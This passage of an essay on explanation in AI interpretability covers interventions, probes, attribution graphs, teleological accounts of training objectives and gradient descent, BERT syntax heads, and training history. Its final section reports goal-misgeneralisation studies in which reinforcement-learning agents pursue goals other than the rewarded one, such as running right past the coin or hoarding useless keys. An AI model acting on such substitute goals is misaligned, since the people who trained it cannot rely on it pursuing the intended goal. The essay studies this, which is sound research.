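An interchange intervention can tell them apart. The researcher runs the network on 2, 3 and 4, for which the answer is 9, and separately on 7, 4 and 1, for which it is 12. The researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces the activations of the chosen units with those from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, S changes from 5 to 11 and c stays at 4, so the answer must go up by 6, to 15. Other hypotheses predict other answers:

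| What the chosen units hold | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 |
| a | 7 + 3 + 4 = 14 |
| b | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 |
| a + b | (7 + 4) + 4 = 15 |
| b + c | 2 + (4 + 1) = 7 |
| a + b + c | 7 + 4 + 1 = 12 |

The answer of 15 is not correct for either set of inputs, which makes it good evidence. A network that had merely memorised its answers would have no reason to produce it. Still, one success could be a coincidence, so the researcher tries many pairs of inputs. Writing a′ and b′ for the numbers from the second run, the hypothesis predicts each time that

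answer after the swap = a′ + b′ + c.

The proportion of pairs for which this holds measures how well the hypothesis fits. If it holds for every pair, the researcher has good evidence about the order of the steps. Explaining how the units carry out each addition would require a more detailed causal model.

An explanation may be good enough even if its prediction holds for only 80% of pairs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation. A rough one might be enough for steering a model's behaviour, whereas guaranteeing that the model is safe would need a much more precise one. On their view, anyone interpreting a network must choose a level of precision and a way to measure it.

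### Methods that describe without intervening

Researchers often use saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders to decide where to intervene in a network, but these methods don't show by themselves that the network used a particular internal state to produce its output.

A gradient-based saliency map shows how much a tiny change to each pixel or word would affect the output. This is a causal claim about the input, and it leaves out the steps between input and output, as with the label on the apple.

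A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. But the network may never use that information, and a powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that, without proper controls, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network's representations.

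Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions that activations must meet to represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property, so that patching in the wrong information can predictably make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. A successful probe establishes only the first condition, and testing the other two requires interventions.

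Sparse autoencoders address a different problem. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the first one's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f is the strength of that feature and is usually zero. Researchers label a feature, for example as "Golden Gate Bridge", by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

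The label records a correlation between the feature and certain texts, so it could be right about those texts and still be wrong about how the feature affects the output. A researcher can test that effect by suppressing or strengthening the feature, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe recent calls for researchers to do so. The method also assumes that concepts combine by addition and that few are active at once, and it will describe a network in these terms even if those assumptions are wrong.

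| Method | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | This part of the input affects the output |
| Probe | These activations contain information about a property |
| Sparse autoencoder, without further tests | This pattern of activity goes with certain texts |
| Activation patching | These activations make a difference between two prompts |
| Interchange intervention | These activations play the part that a stated hypothesis gives them |

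### Attribution graphs

For the experiments described so far, a researcher needs some idea of where to look. Researchers can use attribution graphs to generate hypotheses about the steps between a prompt and a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

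The researchers first train a replacement for the neurons that work on each position separately. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses many features, few of which are active at once, but it is trained to reproduce what the neurons add at each layer. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. The researchers then run a prompt, keep the attention heads' proportions from the original model, and add error terms to correct any difference between the replacement and the original.

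With the attention proportions fixed, each feature's effect on a later feature is simple to calculate:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and the weight of its connection to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature. The sum of all contributions to a feature determines whether it becomes active. A graph of these contributions can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes those that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the graph's nodes, and the smaller graph explains only 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

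Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, or it might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The graph contained both a direct path and a path through features for Texas.

They tested this on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on a group of features that promote the names of capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened that group and left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is hard to explain if the model only had a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

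Such clear results are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small part of the mechanisms involved. They present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, so the examples can't show how often the model works the same way on other prompts.

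The replacement can also misrepresent the model. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the largest replacement, without error terms, gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding prompts that the model answered wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. Adding the error terms makes the replacement's numbers match the model's exactly for a given prompt, but the replacement may still reach them by different steps. Some interventions can't detect this, because the technique holds earlier layers at values that guarantee agreement with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results.

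Fixing the attention proportions creates a more basic gap. The graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the heads moved it. When a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the heads attended. For "ABABA", such a graph could show that information about B reached the last position, but not the matching step that makes an induction head interesting.

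In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released a software library for finding such circuits and connected it to Neuronpedia, an online tool for exploring models, so other researchers can now try the method.

### A global workspace in language models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic make a much more general claim about how language models work. They propose that a small set of a model's representations plays a part similar to that of the global workspace in a theory from neuroscience. On that theory, many specialised processes run separately in the brain, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many processes can read from. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

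To find these representations, they measured how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the final layer at the same and later positions. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix J for each layer:

J = average of (change in final activations / change in this layer's activations)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J, then applying the step that normally turns final activations into token probabilities, gives a ranked list of words. The activations tend to make the model produce these words in some context, now or later. Averaging picks out what the model could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so.

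For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers included "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the other activations unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

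Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept to reach the answer. If the first swap had changed the answer directly, because the pattern for "spider" contained some of the pattern for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

If these representations form a workspace, many different processes should be able to read them. In one test, researchers replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China", making the same swap on several prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across countries, months, animals and number words, the predicted answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, possibly because the patterns for number words don't match the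 way the model represents small numbers.

Another experiment shows why reading a representation is not enough to tell how a model uses it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the supposed workspace. The model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the word lists for both tasks, so a method that only read the activations could easily have suggested that it played the same part in both.

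The researchers also suppressed the ten most active word patterns at each position over a range of layers. Under the strongest ablation, Sonnet 4.5 scored almost zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. It did better on mathematical word problems when it could write out its working. These findings fit the idea that the model needs the workspace to hold intermediate results while it reasons.

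To test whether the word patterns were special, the researchers found another representation of each intermediate concept without using J, then split it into a word-pattern part and a remainder. The word patterns accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation in the representation, yet swapping them changed the answer as predicted on 61% of prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer as predicted on 28% of prompts, and on 6% when the researchers kept that swap from affecting the word patterns in later layers. This is stronger evidence than the spider example because it compares the proposed workspace with everything else that represented the same concept.

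However, the method covers only concepts that a single token can express, and the researchers expect it to capture the workspace only approximately. It shows that the model uses "spider" as an intermediate step to reach 8, but not how particular heads and neurons get from webs to spiders or from spiders to their number of legs. The comparison with the brain is only partial. Information in the model passes forward through the layers once for each token, whereas the theory of the brain relies on loops. The researchers have also not shown that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised modules.

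### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a successful intervention may leave more than one explanation standing. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, argue that several circuits can fit the same behaviour. A version of the adding network shows how. Suppose it computes a + b twice, in units u and v, and takes whichever is larger before adding c:

answer = max(u, v) + c

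If the inputs are positive and a researcher sets either u or v to zero, the other still supplies the right sum. Two circuits, one with u and one with v, therefore each give every answer correctly. A researcher who looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced the behaviour could find either and take it for the whole explanation.

More interventions would help in this case. Setting both units to zero breaks the addition, so at least one of them is needed. With the inputs 2, 3 and 4, changing only u from 5 to 11 raises the answer to 15, but changing it from 5 to 2 has no effect, because v is still 5. The best description includes both units and the step that chooses between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply along these lines, since they argue that a network has a unique underlying explanation and require researchers to match the network's steps as well as its outputs.

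Some ambiguities are harder to resolve. The hypothesis that the network stores twice the sum and halves it later would pass the same swap tests as the hypothesis that it stores the sum. This ambiguity seems harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ambiguity matters more when two explanations imply different behavior on unfamiliar inputs, but in that case the researcher can look for an input that distinguishes them.

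*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) raises a deeper problem for causal abstraction. To test a hypothesis about a network, researchers must map the network's activations to the variables in the hypothesis. If they may use any mapping, however complicated, the test becomes trivial, because the mapping itself can perform the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

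A network might keep a, b and c in three separate units, x, y and z, and add them all in a single last step, without ever computing a + b on its own. A researcher could still define S as x + y and test the hypothesis that the network first computes S and then adds c. To swap the value of S from a run on 7, 4 and 1 into a run on 2, 3 and 4, the researcher would set x and y to 7 and 4. With z still at 4, the network would answer 15, as the hypothesis predicts. The researcher could also claim that the network first computes D = a − b, and then D + 2b + c. D is 3 for the inputs 7, 4 and 1, so swapping it into the run on 2, 3 and 4 should give 3 + 6 + 4 = 13. If the researcher defines D as x − y and keeps y at 3, x must be set to 6, and the network answers 13. Both hypotheses pass the test, although the network computes neither a + b nor a − b as a separate step.

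Restricting the mapping can rule out false hypotheses, but the right restriction depends on how networks store information, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out. If each variable had to correspond to a single unit, both false hypotheses would fail. So would some true ones, because real networks often spread a concept over many neurons. Allowing only linear mappings is less strict, but the false hypothesis that uses x + y would still pass, because x + y is linear.

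Researchers can at least state the mapping as part of the hypothesis and try the same procedure on a network with random weights. If the procedure also finds the algorithm there, the match comes from the mapping rather than from anything the network learned. The same kind of comparison exposed the weakness of many probes. Causal abstraction can still be useful despite the objection, but a high score means little unless one also knows how flexible the mapping was allowed to be.

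### Labels that assign a function

Mechanistic explanations often use names that describe what a part does. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They called some of its attention heads "name movers" because these heads copy a name, here "Mary", to the position where the model predicts the next word. One could object that such a name adds a purpose to an explanation that was supposed to contain only causes.

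The attention head's label is compatible with a mechanistic explanation if it describes only a causal role in Cummins's sense. Interventions can test whether the head has that role. If the head contributes to the prediction by copying a name, then changing which name it copies should change the prediction.

"Name mover" sounds like a general description of what the head does, but the evidence comes from one type of sentence. Ameisen and colleagues point out that large components such as attention heads play many unrelated roles across different texts. The same head might do something else in a recipe or a piece of code, and researchers would need to intervene there to find out. Labels for features have a similar weakness, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that theirs are very rough and miss considerable detail.

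Saying that a network misrepresents something requires a stronger notion of function. If a researcher patches in the wrong information and the model treats an ant as a spider, the intervention shows only that changing the activations changed the output. To call the activations mistaken, one also needs a standard for what they are supposed to indicate. Philosophers such as Millikan and Neander would look for that standard in the history that explains why the activations are there.

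## Teleological explanation from training: what a network and its parts are for

On Millikan's and Neander's accounts, a heart's function depends on the history of hearts. The corresponding history of a neural network is mostly its training, so training might determine what an activation is supposed to indicate. But people can mean several things by what a network is "for".

People who say what a network is for may mean what its designers intended. If a company builds a language model to help students find sources, that intention explains why the company chose certain data and paid for the training. People may also mean the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. In pretraining this is the loss on the next token, which doesn't measure whether the model helps students. Or they may mean the function of a component, such as an attention head that carries surnames forward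 to later tokens. No designer planned that function, and the loss doesn't specify it.

These purposes can conflict. An invented reference fails both the student and the designers, but a model that gives high probability to plausible-looking references may well have a low loss, since real references look like that too. Whether the model has goals of its own is a separate question, because a process that favours something can produce a system that doesn't pursue it. Natural selection, for example, favours having offspring but produced people who use contraception.

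### Predicting errors from the training objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used the training objective to predict where language models would make mistakes. They call this the teleological approach and compare it with a method from biology. Clark's nutcrackers are birds that store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later, so a biologist would expect them to have good spatial memories. On tests of this, they do beat scrub jays, which are related birds that rely less on stored seeds.

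A language model is a transformer trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. People then use it for something else, such as arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues compare this with human back pain. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, so walking upright strains the spine.

One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, called rot-13, is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. Each coded message has one correct decoding, and the same rule works for any sentence. The researchers nevertheless predicted that models would make more mistakes when the correct decoding was an improbable piece of text. They argued from Bayes' rule, by which the best output is the one that maximises

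P(input | output) × P(output).

Here P(input | output) measures how well the coded message fits a proposed decoding, and P(output) is how probable that decoding is as text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong decoding a fit of zero, so the probability of the text wouldn't matter. A trained network only approximates the fit, so it gives some wrong decodings a fit above zero. If the message fits the right sentence 20 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 100 times more probable as text, the wrong sentence gets five times the probability of the right one.

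To test this, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. In one sentence it turned the made-up name "Annathon" into "Annabeth", the sort of mistake we would expect if the argument is right.

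The same effect appeared in other tasks. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was improbable. The researchers also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity. GPT-4 translated English into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, with 42% accuracy, and into a rare form with 23%. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

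A more specific prediction was that the probability of the input would matter less than the probability of the output. Output probability should matter whenever a model is unsure of the answer, but input probability should matter only when the task depends on experience with that particular input. When encoding sentences in rot-13, GPT-4 scored 21% on probable inputs and 11% on improbable ones, and the older GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. This result supports the approach more strongly than the general finding that models do better on familiar things, because fewer other theories would predict it.

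McCoy and colleagues explain GPT-4's behavior at Marr's computational level, which doesn't specify the mechanism. They don't claim that GPT-4 calculates the two probabilities and multiplies them.

### What the objective leaves unexplained

These mistakes don't lower the loss. A model that decoded every rot-13 message perfectly would have a lower loss on such messages than one that wrote "Annabeth". The objective helps explain which mistakes the network tends to make, but to predict that it will make any, one also has to assume that it learned the rule imperfectly, and that assumption is about the network's limits and its data.

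Even then, the same mistakes could have another source. A person decoding a message by hand might also misread an odd sentence as a sensible one, although nobody trained that person to predict the next word. McCoy and colleagues accept that teleological explanations can mislead, as they sometimes do in biology. They left out instruction tuning, the later training that adjusts a model to people's preferences, because it is much shorter than pretraining.

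Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, explain similar results by memorisation. They asked models to encode and decode 25 texts in ordinary English and 25 made of nonsense words, using several shifts. When they simply asked GPT-4o to decode a text, without giving it examples, its accuracy was:

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
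| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

A shift of 3 is more common online than the other two. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of some English words. The table fits this, because a model that had only practised the rule for a shift of 3 should have done better with that shift on nonsense words too. But the gap between 28% and 40% is only three texts.

Memorisation and the training objective can both be part of the explanation, because memorisation is a proposed mechanism and a model can lower its loss by memorising any text that recurs. If the probability of the text biases the model against the right answer, its wrong answers should tend to be more probable than the right ones, whereas the memorisation account predicts only that the model will fail when it hasn't memorised the answer.

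Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tested for a bias where there was nothing to decode. They gave small models random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts, from 0 to 25, had produced each one. Their statistical model has the form

observed preference = prior preference + evidence in the prompt + noise,

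with each preference measured as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. A random string gives no evidence for any shift, so the middle term is zero. The models, which came from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, still clearly preferred some shifts to others.

This supports the idea that a model can lean towards certain answers before it has any evidence. But each model had its own preferences. Since all of them had learned to predict text, the differences must come from something else, such as the data or the architecture. To test the effect of the data, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one of them on text in which every shift is equally common. To test the effect of the objective, they would have to keep the data the same and train a model to do something other than predict the next word.

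### Models trained to reason

OpenAI changed the objective for its 2024 model o1, using reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem in writing before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. It also tended to write more tokens of reasoning when the answer was improbable.

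Task rarity affected o1 less than it had affected earlier models. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but it did worse on the rare ones when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% and 100%), but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

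McCoy and colleagues count both the improvement and the remaining effect of probability as support for their approach. They attribute the improvement to training on reasoning and the remaining effect to next-word prediction, which they assume was also part of o1's training, although OpenAI had not published the details. This is plausible, but it is an easy explanation to give after seeing the results, since they could also have credited the training on reasoning if the effect had vanished. Predicting in advance how much each stage of training should matter would be a harder test of the approach.

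Later work also finds that models trained to reason have trouble with unfamiliar tasks. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) tests GPT-5 on short programs that compare two numbers, written in either a standard or a less expected form, with 1,681 pairs of numbers for each measurement. GPT-5 needed more tokens for the less expected form, and even with a higher token limit it was still less accurate on it than on the standard form. The paper attributes this to expectations that GPT-5 absorbed in training.

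*Strategy-Induct* (2026) introduces a method for generating task instructions and tests it on shift ciphers with several kinds of model, including some trained to reason. The instructions helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, possibly because they included steps for handling shifts that run past the end of the alphabet. If so, uncommon shifts are hard partly because the model has to choose the right steps, and it may be able to carry out those steps once it is given them.

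Comparisons between different ciphers are harder to interpret because some ciphers are inherently more difficult than others. In *CipherBank* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded 80% of short texts in one cipher and under 1% in two others. All three results concern unfamiliar tasks and formats, so they do not show how much the probability of the answer itself affects the newest reasoning models.

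### Whether gradient descent gives parts selected functions

Even if the training objective explains a network's mistakes, the network's individual parts may not have functions. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), one could say that a configuration of weights has the function of doing whatever it did to lower the loss during training. This extends teleosemantics, a family of theories in which what a state represents depends on its function, which usually comes from natural selection. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) adapts ideas from the same theories to explain how an AI system's states could have meaning.

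The equation for gradient descent lends some support to this. Suppose a weight w in an attention head affects the loss L only through the head's contribution a to later layers. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) × (∂a/∂w).

Gradient descent changes an attention head's weights according to how the head's contribution affects the loss. If carrying a surname forward makes the next token easier to predict, gradient descent will tend to strengthen the weights that carry it. The finished head is then the way it is partly because of what it did earlier in training, which is close to Wright's condition that a thing is there because of what it does.

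Natural selection acts on a population, in which animals with longer legs might escape predators more often and leave more young, whereas gradient descent changes a single network. It never compares two versions of an attention head and copies the better one. Neander's account refers to earlier parts of the same type, and the only candidate for such a part is the same head at an earlier training step. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that teleosemantics requires a history of selection "of the appropriate kind", and critics can deny that training qualifies.

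*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) argues that selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. Its example, adapted from Richard Dawkins and Neander, is a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who tried one random combination per second would need about 10²⁵ years to find the right one. If each wheel stayed put once it showed the right letter, the search would take about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and it makes no copies of itself.

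Arthur gives three conditions for cumulative selection. The features of a system must vary at random, some states must last longer than others, and each state must last about as long as the states just before it. In gradient descent, the weights vary because each step uses a random sample of the training data. Weights that give a high loss have large gradients and soon change, whereas weights close to the best values change little. Small steps keep each state similar to the last. He concedes that the variation isn't purely random, since the gradient directs it, but replies that animal breeders also control variation and we still call breeding selection.

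A difficulty with this argument is that useless weights can last too. If a weight has no effect on the loss, then ∂L/∂w = 0 and gradient descent doesn't change it, just as it doesn't change a weight that already has the best value. Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which removes some useless weights but wouldn't remove a useless effect of a useful weight. If the weights that carry surnames forward also happen to carry the comma after them, carrying the comma may be a useless side effect, like the noise of the heart. Arthur himself says that only evidence can decide between an explanation by selection and one by neutral change.

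The function of a particular attention head depends on whether one of its effects made a difference to the weights it ended up with, and calling gradient descent "selection" does little to settle that. Two networks that work alike can also differ in function because they have different histories. One researcher set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, giving its neurons much the same causal roles as those in InceptionV1. If the hand-set neurons have functions that explain their presence, those functions come from the researcher's intention, not from training.

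### Changing the training to test a function

Researchers can study what a part does by altering the training that produces it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads link words that are grammatically related. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head might attend from "nests" to "ugly" and another from "nests" to "builds".

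Earlier researchers had found that removing such heads from a finished model did more harm than removing other heads. Chen and colleagues thought this was weak evidence that the model relied on such heads for grammar. The pattern might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, but so entangled with other parts that removing it disrupts the whole network. It might also be what biologists call a spandrel, a side effect that looks important. The strength of the pattern did not correlate with the models' abilities across training runs, which gave some reason to doubt that the models relied on it.

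The researchers first watched the pattern form. It appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps into training. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at a test of grammar in which it had to give the higher score to the acceptable sentence of each pair. They then trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

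A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative one rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs of each kind, were:

| Training | Loss on hidden words | Grammar score | Score on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pattern promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

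Using a penalty to suppress the pattern throughout training lowered the grammar score and prevented its sudden rise. This is better evidence than removing heads at the end, because the network had all of training to adapt to working without the pattern. It did adapt to some extent, since it scored above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The penalty may also have done harm for reasons unrelated to grammar, because it discouraged heads from attending to words that could have been useful in other ways.

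Promoting the pattern left the grammar score unchanged and led to a higher loss than suppressing it did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern competes with another strategy, which begins to appear after about 6,000 steps if the pattern is absent. Briefly suppressing the pattern allowed that strategy to develop and slightly improved the model, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for much longer before lifting the penalty, it never formed with its usual sudden jump. The worst time to lift the penalty was while the other strategy was emerging.

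The experiment shows that the pattern helps a model learn grammar. To call this the pattern's selected function, one must also show that the pattern formed because it helped. The loss fell as the pattern appeared, which suggests that it did, but a by-product could have appeared at the same time. A direct test would remove the benefit while leaving the network free to form the pattern. For instance, researchers could train a model on altered text in which a word's grammatical relations no longer help to predict it. If the heads still linked grammatically related words, they could not be doing so because the links help prediction.

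### Just-so stories

Naomi Saphra, who worked on the BERT experiments, thinks that people often explain trained networks without asking how they developed. Her 2023 article in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, opens with the example of the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was glad to show Christian hospitality. Once people considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved, the host looked more like a victim. Saphra worries that interpretability researchers tell similar "just-so stories", which give a feature a pleasing purpose that may be unrelated to why it is there.

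One of Saphra's examples concerns models that represent grammatically related words in similar ways. Such a model may have learned the structure of sentences, but "football" and "match" might also have similar representations just because they often occur together. She finds the grammatical explanation more convincing because models learn local relations first during training, and they learn longer ones more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases.

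A defender of studying finished networks can reply that many explanations make no claim about origins. A researcher can find out what an attention head contributes now without knowing how it formed, as Harvey did with the heart. Saphra grants much of this. She says that some simple claims need no history, and that causal claims need interventions, so watching training is not enough to support them. She also lists purposes that seemed obvious to ancient people, namely that eyes see, hearts pump blood and "brains are refrigerators". The last was close to Aristotle's view, and it shows that a purpose can seem obvious and still be wrong.

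The reply works for causal roles, but not for the further claims that a head is there in order to do what it does or that it would appear again in another network because it is useful. A single finished network gives little evidence for either claim.

### Checkpoints and training data

To get that evidence, researchers can look at checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. In The Gradient, Saphra recommends applying any interpretation method to several checkpoints as well as to the finished model. Some families of language models, such as Pythia, have public checkpoints.

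She gives an example from her own work, in which she and her colleagues trained the same text classifier many times and found that the resulting models fell into distinct clusters, which handled new kinds of text differently. They suspected that some training runs became stuck in one cluster, but those runs might only have been slower and would later have joined the other. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, though some other models moved to the better cluster.

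Checkpoints show when a feature appeared. Training-data attribution tries to find out which training examples were responsible for it, or for a particular output. In principle, one could train the model again without an example z and see what happens to the loss on an output y:

influence of z on y = (loss on y without z) − (loss on y with z).

A positive number means that z made y more probable. Training a large model again for every example would cost far too much, so researchers use approximations. One follows from the equation for gradient descent. A single small step on z changes the loss on y by about

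−η × (∇L(z) · ∇L(y)),

where ∇L is the list of gradients for all the weights, and the dot means that one multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also makes y more probable. The approximation describes one step at one moment, so anyone who wants the influence of z over a whole training run has to combine many such estimates, and errors can build up.

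Suppose training-data attribution traces the title of a reference that a model invented to a few hundred real bibliographies on the same subject. That explanation would be etiological, because it gives part of the output's causal history. But by-products also have causal histories, so it wouldn't show that the title, or any part of the network, is for anything. The same is true of a series of checkpoints in which an attention head begins to carry surnames forward at a certain step.

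The training history supports a teleological explanation only if it shows that the head's effect helped to produce or preserve it. Researchers could use checkpoints from around the time the head formed to find the training examples that did most to strengthen its weights. If those were mostly passages in which an earlier surname helped to predict a later token, that would be evidence that the head formed because it carried surnames. If surnames made no difference in those passages, the head probably formed for some other reason, even if it now helps the model write references.

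## Teleological explanation from goals attributed to the model

Knowing what training rewarded doesn't tell us what goal, if any, the trained network acts on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, and it generally ignored the coin.

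Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The network kept its skills in the new levels but acted as though it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded. A network that got stuck or ran into enemies would instead have lost its skills. The reward was set correctly, but "reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, and the second seems to have been easier to learn.

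### Which goal the behaviour fits

A network that ignores the coin will still run into it on some levels. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, reports that a network trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained network may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

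More varied training can separate the two goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the network went for the coin much more reliably in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a network that was trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level and could then find coins anywhere.

The original network's behaviour fits the goal "go to the wall" as well as "go right", because the coin stood next to a wall during training. To test which goal the network had learned, Langosco and colleagues made a wall that the character could pass through. The character reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which supports "go right". But the system also estimated the reward it could expect, and this estimate was highest when the character was touching the wall. Seeing a coin made no clear difference to the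 estimate. The actions and the estimates therefore suggested different goals, neither of which was to reach the coin.

In one of their maze games, a network learned to reach a yellow line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. In another game, a network earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network went out of its way, before opening the last chests, to collect keys it could never use. During training, anyone could have predicted its behaviour quite well by assuming that it was trying to open chests.

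All this assumes that the network has some goal, rather than a set of fixed responses. Langosco and colleagues compared these two hypotheses in a small grid, using a method from Laurent Orseau and others. On the first hypothesis, an agent is heading for some square but the researcher doesn't know which, so the probability of a path is

P(path | agent) = sum over squares g of P(path | heading for g) × P(g).

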